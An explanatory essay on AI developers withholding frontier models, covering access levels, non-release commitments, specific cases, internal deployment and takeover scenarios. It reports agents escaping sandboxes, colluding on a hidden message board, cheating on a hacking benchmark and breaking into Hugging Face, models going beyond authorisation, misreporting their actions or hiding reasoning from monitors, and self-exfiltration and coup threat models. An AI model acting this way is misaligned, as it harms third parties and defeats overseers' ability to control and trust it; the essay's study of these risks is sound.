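# Withholding advanced AI models from release, and how outsiders could verify it

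## What non-release means and which models have been withheld

Withholding an advanced AI model from release means training it and then preventing some or all outsiders from using or copying it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable models, have each done this, for reasons ranging from a model's skill at finding software flaws to its tendency to go beyond what users authorised. Developers usually still make use of a withheld model. They may run it internally, give a few partners access, or release a closely related model months later, and the public mostly learns of these choices from the developers themselves. Checking a promise of non-release starts with establishing what the developer promised, which requires some technical terms and a clear definition of "release".

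### Weights, training, inference and distillation

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set by training. During training, computers run the function on examples, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. For a frontier model (one near the limit of current ability), this can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a set of files. Copying them costs almost nothing compared with producing them, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without asking its developer.

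Publishing a model differs in practice from selling access to it mainly because publishing gives people the weights. Running a finished model, called inference, computes an output *f*(*x*; *w*) from a user's text *x* and the weights *w*. Anyone who has *w* can compute that output for any *x*, for as long as they like, and can also train *w* further, for instance to remove the model's refusals. A customer of an online service never receives *w*, only outputs for the texts that the developer is willing to process.

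Distillation narrows that difference. The distiller sends a model many texts, records the outputs, and trains a second model on the recorded pairs until its answers resemble the original's. The distiller never sees *w*, and the result is usually an imperfect copy that does better on the kinds of tasks the recorded outputs covered. Developers take the threat seriously. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for the two models it released in November 2026.

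A derivative is a model made from another model. Ways to make one include distillation, further training, compression (storing the weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper machines) and merging (combining the weights of two models into one set). A developer that withholds a model can still make and release derivatives of it.

### The steps of access

Between a file on a locked disk and a public download lie several intermediate arrangements.

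| Step | Who can use the model | Who can copy the weights | Whether the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored only | Nobody, apart from staff who test it | Staff with access to the storage | There is nothing to take back yet |
| Internal deployment | Staff, and software agents that work for them | Staff with access to the storage or to the computers that run the model | Yes, though the finished work remains |
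| Limited release | Staff and chosen outside partners | The developer's staff; partners receive only outputs | Yes, though partners keep the outputs |
| Hosted access | Any customer whom the developer accepts | The developer's staff, and possibly a cloud company that runs the service; customers can distil from outputs | Yes, though outputs and distilled models remain |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computers | Anyone | No |

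The last column needs some caution because a developer can switch off a hosted service in minutes but cannot recall the code that customers wrote with the model or a rival model distilled from it. Every step beyond storage leaves something the developer cannot take back, and with open weights that is the model itself.

The column on copying assumes that the developer's security holds. A thief could put the weights in outside hands without anyone having decided to release them, and so, in principle, could the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists "self-exfiltration" among six dangers: the model would copy itself out of the company's systems and run on its own somewhere else. Anthropic wrote that the model had no permission to manage access controls. It added, however, that the model had the opportunity to attempt most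 of the actions on the list, so the company could not rule any of them out by pointing to limited access. (The overall risk it judged "very low", though higher than for earlier models.)

Models often move along these steps one at a time. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, only to businesses at first, so that they could fix vulnerabilities before others used the model to find them, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A single model can also be at two steps at once, so whether it counts as "released" depends on the configuration. In November, OpenAI released the next version of Astra to ordinary subscribers with strict limits on cybersecurity help, and planned to offer a configuration with fewer refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted by thezvi.

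### The parts of a complete commitment

A non-release commitment is a developer's promise to withhold a specified model from specified outside parties, either for a set period or until set conditions are met. A complete written commitment must cover six points.

- Which model. Training produces many saved versions, and one product name can cover several of them. A promise about "our next model" is close to empty if the developer decides afterwards which set of weights the phrase referred to.
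- Which derivatives and outputs. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, a report for the news site Axios, describes an Anthropic mathematician who presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. The model stayed inside and its output went out. Few people would object to a published proof. But a promise that leaves outputs unmentioned also leaves the developer free to train a public product on them.
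- Which outsiders. The general public is the obvious group. Less obvious ones are business partners, contractors, government agencies, and the cloud companies on whose machines the model may run.
- How long. Without a duration or a review date, nobody can say whether a later release breaks the promise or simply follows its expiry.
- What ends it. This could be a date, a test result, a new safeguard or a decision by some named body. The harder question is who judges whether the condition holds.
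- Who may check. If only the developer can look, outsiders have its word and whatever leaks.

In a complete commitment, a company might promise to give nobody outside its staff access to a specified set of weights, or to any model trained from those weights or on their outputs, for two years or until a named outside body finds that specified safeguards work. The company would also let that body inspect its records and systems in the meantime. No developer promised anything like that in the four cases below. The cases are still worth checking against the list because they leave out different parts, and each omission creates a different problem for anyone trying to verify the commitment.

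The kind of decision the developer has made also matters. In a delay, the weights exist and the developer expects to share them on some date or once some condition is met, so checking can end then. A permanent refusal to release has to hold for as long as any copy exists, which could mean through changes of management and ownership. If the developer refuses to train the model at all, there are no weights to steal and no model for staff to use, and a checker would have to monitor computing chips instead of tracking files.

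The training measures the companies have announced look like delays. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* mentions a temporary halt in September 2026 to the training of some of OpenAI's most advanced models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for a recent model to allow for more security.

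### GPT-2: a delay that ended in open weights

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. The company cited the risk of malicious use, such as the mass production of misleading news, and said it would discuss the policy again in public after six months. It released larger versions in May and August. In November 2019 OpenAI published the full weights, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

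This was fairly specific compared with later cases. OpenAI identified the model, withheld it from everyone except some research partners, and said when it would review the decision. It set no test that would end the delay and gave no outsider the right to check anything, though there was also less to check, since a text generator of that size was of little use for running a company. The delay ended after nine months, when OpenAI published the model's weights, a step that cannot be reversed.

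In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, two recent graduates of Brown University published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves. By the autumn, OpenAI was withholding something that people could get elsewhere. In every case here, a developer's promise to withhold a model covers only its own copies and doesn't stop others from training a similar one.

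### Claude Mythos Preview: partners first, then the public

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview for a while. According to the company's April 2026 risk update, it deployed the model internally first, then gave it to a small set of external customers through a research access programme. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and also in model training and security work, in some settings without frequent human involvement. General customers could not use it because, according to a report by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC based on BBC coverage, it was too good at finding dormant software bugs.

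On 28 May, seven weeks after the risk update, Anthropic announced that it had made "swift progress" on stronger safeguards and expected to offer Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). KBC reported that the company publicly released a version of Mythos several months after first withholding it.

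Anthropic almost certainly did not break a promise, because it is hard to find one that it could have broken. In the risk update, the company described who had access at the time but did not say how long the restriction would last. The condition that ended the restriction, better safeguards, became prominent when Anthropic announced that it was close to meeting it, and Anthropic itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough. The decision may have been sensible, since holding a model back until the safeguards are better is a large part of what a delay is for, but outsiders had no way to predict or check it.

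The phrase "a version of" is also ambiguous. The public product could have been the same weights behind new filters, the same weights after more training, or a related model from the same line of research. Most of these would count as release under a commitment that covered derivatives, but a commitment that covered only the original weights would have let Anthropic release a near-identical model without technically breaking it.

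Because the model was not generally available, Anthropic left the dangers of external use out of its April assessment. The safety argument therefore depended partly on non-release, so the assessment would not automatically apply to a version that anyone could buy.

### Model 2: used heavily, with no plan to release

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed Model 2, a stronger model with no product name. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, quotes the report: "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally." Anthropic staff were using Model 2 and its released relative Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work (long tasks a model carries out largely on its own) and data generation.

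It is unclear how much stronger Model 2 is. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic calls it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and considers the gap smaller than the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Model 2 led by 1.5 points on a composite index of capability, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of ordinary progress. The lead looked larger on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability. Anthropic acknowledged being less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer showed gains.

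Mowshowitz writes that the model "is going to be internal-use only", which is stronger than anything Anthropic has said on record. Anthropic's phrase "do not currently have plans" covers only the present, so the company could change its plans without contradicting itself. Anthropic went slightly further in its comment to Axios, placing Model 2 among "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release". Even that reads as a description of routine research practice, with no safety threshold and no event that would trigger a change. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic may be withholding the model because it is specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or liable to speed up competitors if released.

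The statement addresses only some of the six points. It identifies a model, though by a label that means nothing outside the report, and it excludes outsiders in general. It gives no duration and no condition for ending. It also does not mention derivatives or outputs, which matters because one of the model's main uses is to generate data. If Anthropic uses any of that data to train a product it sells, some of Model 2's ability reaches the public through distillation, even though its weights remain unreleased.

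There is also little checking, although Anthropic disclosed more than it had to. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic explained that it publishes a system card (a document on a model's abilities and safety tests) each time it releases a model, while Risk Reports cover the dangers of its AI systems more broadly. A model that is never released therefore gets no system card, and the Risk Report may be the only place where the public hears of it. The August edition covered events up to 15 July. thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, had the authority to request an external review of the report but had not used it.

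### GPT-6.1 Astra: one release cancelled, a successor sold

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain also faulted how the model reported its work to users, and described a trade-off in which a model that pushes on through obstacles is less lazy but more likely to overstep. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions.

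The reason for withholding is clearer here than in the other three cases, but what OpenAI committed to do is less clear. The decision covered one model and one planned launch. The statement, as the press reported it, set no test score that a later version would have to reach and did not rule out internal use. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe whether a model stays in the company or goes to users, and that the bar is "extremely high" for models that go to users. This suggests that staff could use a model that misses the bar for customers.

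OpenAI continued to release other models. A spokesperson said the same day that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News. At its developer conference, which opened the next day, OpenAI upgraded the lighter model in the family to GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. In November, seven weeks after the cancelled launch, OpenAI began selling a higher-numbered Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November.

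The successor is in some respects more dangerous than the model already on sale. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for September's GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It is also the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. In response, OpenAI tightened its default limits on cybersecurity requests. Before widening the model's internal use in Codex, its programming tool, the company tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

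OpenAI evidently thought that GPT-6.2 Astra cleared the bar GPT-6.1 Astra had missed, or that the new safeguards made up the difference. In the system card passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that both 6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. Honest reporting to users was one of the two things on which Jain had faulted GPT-6.1 Astra. But the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 Astra could well have improved a good deal on GPT-6.1 Astra and still fallen short of GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had published its threshold, outsiders could have easily checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra met it.

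It also matters which model GPT-6.2 Astra was built from. OpenAI could have trained GPT-6.1 Astra further, distilled it, or started again from an earlier model. The September statement, as the press reported it, would not have barred any of these.

### The staff debate of November 2026

Each of these decisions concerned a single model. On 24 November 2026 Mills reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public as a general rule and deploy them only internally. Some wanted to stop training new models entirely, while others thought the safety problems could be fixed. According to Mills's sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release.

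Some of the worries behind the debate are technical. Developers rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. More capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions. Researchers had also counted on reading the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they act. The sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a false account for the people monitoring them.

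In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected to the idea that withholding solves the problem, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said Anthropic's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

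How much weight can the report bear? Mills drew on more than two dozen sources and named none of them. Some work at the two companies and some do not, and the article gives no count for either group, so it cannot show what share of employees holds which view. The headline, about models "too powerful to ever release", is also stronger than the body, where part of the staff expects a fix. That a serious debate is under way seems well supported all the same, given the number of sources and the fact that neither company's quoted reply denies it. Some politicians took it as settled. Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too ...*

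Some insiders favour a compromise, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, in which the companies would keep the full models to themselves and offer access through particular enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications. Among the steps of access, this is hosted access with narrower products. Outsiders would still receive the model's outputs but not its weights, so a developer that promised to keep its best model "internal" on these terms would have to specify whether a customer of its mathematics product counts as a user of the withheld model.

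## What follows when the strongest model stays with its developer

Every frontier model is at first available only to its developer. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic deploys its frontier models to its own staff before releasing them to customers. The employees who want to stop public releases would therefore be extending this existing stage. The record of this stage, much of it from the spring and summer of 2026, is the best evidence so far of how containment works in practice.

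### The case for containment

Fewer people can misuse a model if its developer doesn't release it. Anthropic's February assessment covers, among other dangers, the risk that individuals or small groups with limited resources might use AI to obtain chemical or biological weapons. To stop customers from doing this, the company runs classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges), vets anyone who wants an exemption, and searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse. Any of these safeguards can fail, but the developer doesn't need them against people who have no access to the model.

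Withholding a model from release only loosely limits how many people can use it, and the safety gained depends on that number. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access, vetted by outside vendors, many of which had weak screening. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, the still withheld Mythos Preview.

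Containment also lets a developer correct mistakes before they spread. Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it. OpenAI quarantined the weights of an internal model after its agents attacked another company in July 2026. This advantage is large over open weights but smaller over hosted access, where it depends on how much harm customers can do before the developer notices.

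The developers' other argument is that withholding a model gives defenders time. Mythos Preview was the first language model that could find severe software vulnerabilities automatically and in large numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A developer with such a model can look for flaws in widely used software and have them repaired before attackers get an equivalent tool. Anthropic's search, Project Glasswing, found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the models that carried out the July attack. If that's right, the defenders' head start lasts only until others catch up, and never releasing the model would help them little more than delaying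 its release until then.

### A laboratory without products

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in 2024 to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without selling lesser models first. The company still describes itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product" in SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). A laboratory without customers has no launch dates to meet and no product revenue to protect, so it has less reason to ship a system before it believes the system is safe.

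SSI still needs money and chips. It has raised $7 billion, and some of its investors are thought to be pressing for progress towards a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. Nvidia, an outside supplier with a stake in SSI's growth, invested in July 2026 after getting what the two companies call "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. Nvidia's new chips are to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold.

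Sutskever has also qualified the original plan. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that even a straight shot would involve gradual release. "Gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan," he said, as quoted by the Marketing AI Institute. He also described superintelligence as a system that would keep learning after deployment, rather than a finished mind. Testing before release cannot cover abilities that such a system acquires afterwards, which is a problem for strict containment. In August 2026 the SSI investor Gavin Baker said that the company meant to launch its first language model within days, Globes reported. Even SSI, the laboratory most closely identified with building in private, seems to regard containment as temporary.

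### Fewer safeguards and wider permissions

The same weights can be more dangerous inside a company than outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that customers usually get a model with refusal training, content filters and limits on use, while staff may work with a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. An internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Developers accept this because their users are employees rather than strangers and a less restricted model is more useful for research. In a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, thezvi lists a case in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

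In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Copies of these models worked on tasks as agents, using software tools. OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent's actions can affect. Many of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact each other. On 12 May, one agent left a note for the others in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. By the end of the month, agents had reached the internet through that service, and in June they gained administrator rights over it. Their heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

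By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board and were online again. They then began searching other companies' systems for answers to the tests. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, fully controlled at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

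Most of this was the work of one internal-only model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1. Nobody had told its agents to attack a real company. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but reasoned that the scoring would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scoring did no such check, so the break-in could not have earned them anything. (Some agents refused to take part. Another stopped because it judged the attack unauthorised, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO".)

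OpenAI's explanation emphasizes missing safeguards. Its customers get models with instructions, classifiers and automatic review that did not apply in the tests. In an evaluation built after the incident, OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT setup could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. The company already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It believes its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both claims come from OpenAI and benefit from hindsight, since the company improved its monitors while studying this incident. They may not predict how well the safeguards would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

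People also missed warnings. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the messages meant. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that all these warnings came before 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine.

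This is only partly an argument against withholding models. A developer has to test a model before releasing it, so a model intended for customers could have escaped in the same way, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did join in. The immediate fault was that OpenAI ran very capable agents with weak isolation and little monitoring. But a developer that plans to sell a model eventually has to build protections good enough for outside users. If it never plans to sell the model, the model could stay under the looser internal rules for as long as it is in use, unless the company chooses to tighten them.

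OpenAI has tightened its safeguards. It now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules look sensible, but OpenAI wrote them and could relax them without anyone outside noticing.

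Anthropic drew a more cautious conclusion from the summer's incidents, which included break-ins by its own models. In August it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported the old rating and that the change reflected uncertainty. Senior people at the company had argued on both sides, according to a review of the draft that Mythos 5 wrote at Anthropic's request and that Anthropic later published.

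### Research speed and a hidden lead

A developer can also use a withheld model to build its successor. The model writes code, generates training data and helps with experiments, so researchers finish the next model sooner. If that model is better at research, the one after it may come sooner still. Kwon and Casper point out that a company's private use of its best model therefore affects which products the public gets and when.

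Anthropic estimates that Claude writes a large majority of the code the company adds to its production systems, and that its research is "significantly faster" as a result but not yet twice as fast, The Next Web reported. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with the pace before AI assistance, as the point where self-improvement may start to become a serious concern. In August it judged that it had not reached that point, but its best tests had stopped registering gains and so could not have shown a sudden jump.

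OpenAI has mostly published targets. Sam Altman, its chief executive, set goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In September, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. Neither company's figures directly measure progress, because a model can write most of a company's code without making research much faster. Researchers still have to choose problems, wait for scarce chips and work out what the results mean.

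Suppose one developer's internal model lets it make *m* months of ordinary progress in each calendar month, while a rival makes *r*. After *T* months, the first developer's lead has grown by (*m* − *r*)*T* months of ordinary progress. If *m* = 1.5 and the rival gets no help from AI, so that *r* = 1, the lead grows by six months in a year. If *m* stays below 2, as Anthropic's estimate suggests, the lead over such a rival grows by less than twelve months a year. Real rivals have internal models too, so *r* is above 1 and the lead grows more slowly. Withholding the model would tend to keep *r* lower than selling it would, because rivals could not use it in their own research.

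The public sees neither *m* nor *r*. Outsiders can compare the models that two companies sell, but those may be months behind the models the companies' own researchers use. Model 2's lead of about a month on one index suggests a modest gap in that case, but outsiders know this only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

A model with a role in research could also corrupt the research. In 2025, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave as one of their two main concerns that a misaligned system could help produce later AI systems and its developer could lose control. In its Risk Report, Anthropic considers specific versions of this risk, in which a model might deliberately do poor safety research, poison the training data of its successors, or keep a copy of itself running in the company's systems without oversight.

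Anthropic rated this danger "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote that the danger would become highly plausible if models routinely did major technical work with as little supervision as senior employees get, and that the likelihood would then depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. In the spring, Anthropic's staff let Mythos Preview work under light supervision, which was a step towards that condition but did not meet it.

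### Power in a few hands

Stix and colleagues also worried that a company could accumulate power that no one outside it could detect or restrain. Developers take some version of this concern seriously too. Anthropic's February report warns that rapid automated research under human control could disrupt the balance of power within and between nations.

The most detailed account of how this could end in a seizure of power comes from Forethought, a research institute. Someone who wants to seize a state normally needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently capable AI would reduce this dependence because it could do these people's work. Davidson discusses the argument in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, which begins with how people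 stage coups without AI.

They describe several ways this could happen. Leaders could openly make AI workers loyal to themselves rather than to the law. Someone could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone, and later models built with its help might inherit the loyalty. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Containment directly creates this exclusive access, and it makes a secret loyalty harder to find because independent researchers can't test the model.

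There are good reasons to doubt that such a takeover is close. Several developers are near the frontier, and an exclusive lead of a month or two gives a would-be usurper very little time. Soldiers and police officers are still people, who can refuse orders, so a company could have the best model and still lack any physical means of making a government obey it. The danger would grow mainly as armies and ministries handed work to AI systems that a few people controlled. A takeover would also require the AI to do what the usurpers asked, and current developers can't guarantee that even for ordinary work.

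That last point has led to a disagreement about whether a takeover by people would make a takeover by AI less likely. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant thought that a takeover by people would mostly happen in futures that would otherwise have had no takeover at all. People attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems with a great deal of power and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check, so a misaligned system might keep the power for itself. The participant allowed that if the AI handed power back to the people who had given the orders, that would be some evidence that its alignment had worked. The reply seems right on the main point, that a coup that depended on AI would remove many of the human checks that could catch a misaligned system.

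Nothing like this has happened, and no public evidence shows that current models have the abilities the argument depends on. The argument still matters for non-release commitments, because a promise to withhold a model from outsiders doesn't limit what people at the developer do with it.

### The signals that outsiders lose

Outsiders can learn a lot about a released product, whether or not its developer wants them to. Customers complain about failures, researchers run their own tests, journalists try the product, and rivals have reason to look for its weaknesses. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so regulators cannot reliably find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. Some AI laws impose duties that begin only at release, which leaves the same gap.

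A developer that releases a model also has to settle on a particular version and describe it. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) even for the restricted launch of Mythos Preview. It included findings from an outside group, Eleos AI Research, and Anthropic corrected its account of those findings the next day. Model 2 has no such document, and it had not gone through the company's full set of tests for release. An internal model may also never have a final version, since staff with no launch date can keep training it and connecting it to other systems without stopping to assess it.

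Kwon and Casper slightly overstate it when they say that internal use gives off no signals. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. An outside tip alerted Anthropic to the contractors who were using Mythos Preview. Staff have talked to journalists about unreleased models. But these signals came from an attack, a security failure and leaks, and it would be unwise to count on more of them. An internal model that did exactly what its owner wanted, such as speeding up research or helping a few executives gain influence, might not produce a victim or a tip.

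A developer's own disclosures can fill some of the gap, as Anthropic's have, but the developer chooses what to include. When Mythos 5 reviewed the August report, it criticized Anthropic for entirely removing an incident it described as among the most informative about alignment, and said Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair, but readers still don't know what the incident was.

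In other dangerous industries, the authorities can review a company's work before the public is exposed, while the company keeps its plant or product. Kwon and Casper give the examples of American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies, which submit trial plans to a regulator before testing starts.

### Who might hold a contained model

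So far, a private company has held the strongest model. This has practical advantages, because the people who built the model know its faults, can retrain it, and can shut it down without asking a committee. Competition among several companies also makes it harder for any one of them to dominate. The disadvantage is that the same executives decide how dangerous the model is, how much to use it and what to tell the public, while their company profits from faster research. Investors may push for a release that the safety staff oppose, or for heavier internal use if release is ruled out.

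A government project would remove some of that commercial pressure. A state can fund a model that earns nothing, use its intelligence services to guard the weights, and, at least in a democracy, make officials answer to a legislature. But it would also bring the model closer to the army and the police. Companies control neither, which is one of the better reasons to doubt the coup scenario. Official secrecy could silence the employees and journalists who now provide some of the little information outsiders get. Whatever the project's stated purpose, foreign governments might see it as a military threat and speed up their own projects.

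A third option is a body run jointly by several states, or by a mix of governments, companies and independent members. If several members must consent before the model is run for a new purpose, no single member can secretly turn it against the others. Members could also inspect one another's use, which would restore some of the lost visibility. But decisions would be slower, including urgent ones such as repairing a safeguard or warning software makers about a flaw. Members would also have to give up comparable projects of their own, or the body would only add one more powerful model to those already in private hands.

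Members can share control of a model without each holding a copy, which reduces the risk of theft. If five members each held a copy of the weights, and each copy had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. (The 5% is only an illustration, and real risks would not be fully independent.) A single well-guarded copy that runs only with several members' approval would avoid most of that extra risk. But it has to be stored somewhere, and the host country could seize the machines, so the other members would need a way to detect a seizure quickly and a plan to respond.

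## What follows from wide distribution, and how the two paths compare

The Chinese developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on its own service in August 2026, before anyone could download the model. The company held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hosted and downloadable models carry different risks because a developer can monitor and restrict a hosted model but not downloaded copies.

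### Misuse and correction in a hosted service

A developer that hosts a model can run classifiers on the traffic, ban accounts, and tighten the rules for every customer on the same day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. Only one, a case of distillation, involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Stricter safeguards on those models may be part of the reason. But Anthropic can only report misuse it detects, it picked the most notable cases, and ordinary customers had the strongest models for only part of the period.

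Customers who want to misuse a hosted model can't change its weights, so they have to get round its safeguards from outside. They can use jailbreaks, spread a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests, or open a new account after a ban. The developer can close each route once it notices, and the fix applies to everyone. How well this works depends on how much damage someone can do first. Cutting off a fraudster after a week limits the harm, but someone who gets working instructions for a dangerous pathogen may need the model only once.

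Whoever can correct a released model can also withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government allowed only US citizens to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. One day later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. A foreign business that had built its product on Fable 5 must have found an open model attractive, even a somewhat weaker one, because nobody could withdraw it.

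Outside researchers can test a hosted model, but they see only the outputs of the model and its filters together. The developer can replace the model without telling them, so they may be unable to repeat earlier results. The developer can also close the account of a researcher whose tests look like misuse.

The main attraction for poorer users is that they don't have to buy chips. A small school or clinic can pay for a few requests on a machine it couldn't afford to buy. But the developer sets the price, and the developer or its government decides which countries may buy.

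### The case for gradual deployment

OpenAI has long defended releasing models in steps. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and adapt. Developers also learn from each release, because customers find faults that internal tests miss. Sutskever insists, for similar reasons, that even a laboratory without products should release its AI gradually.

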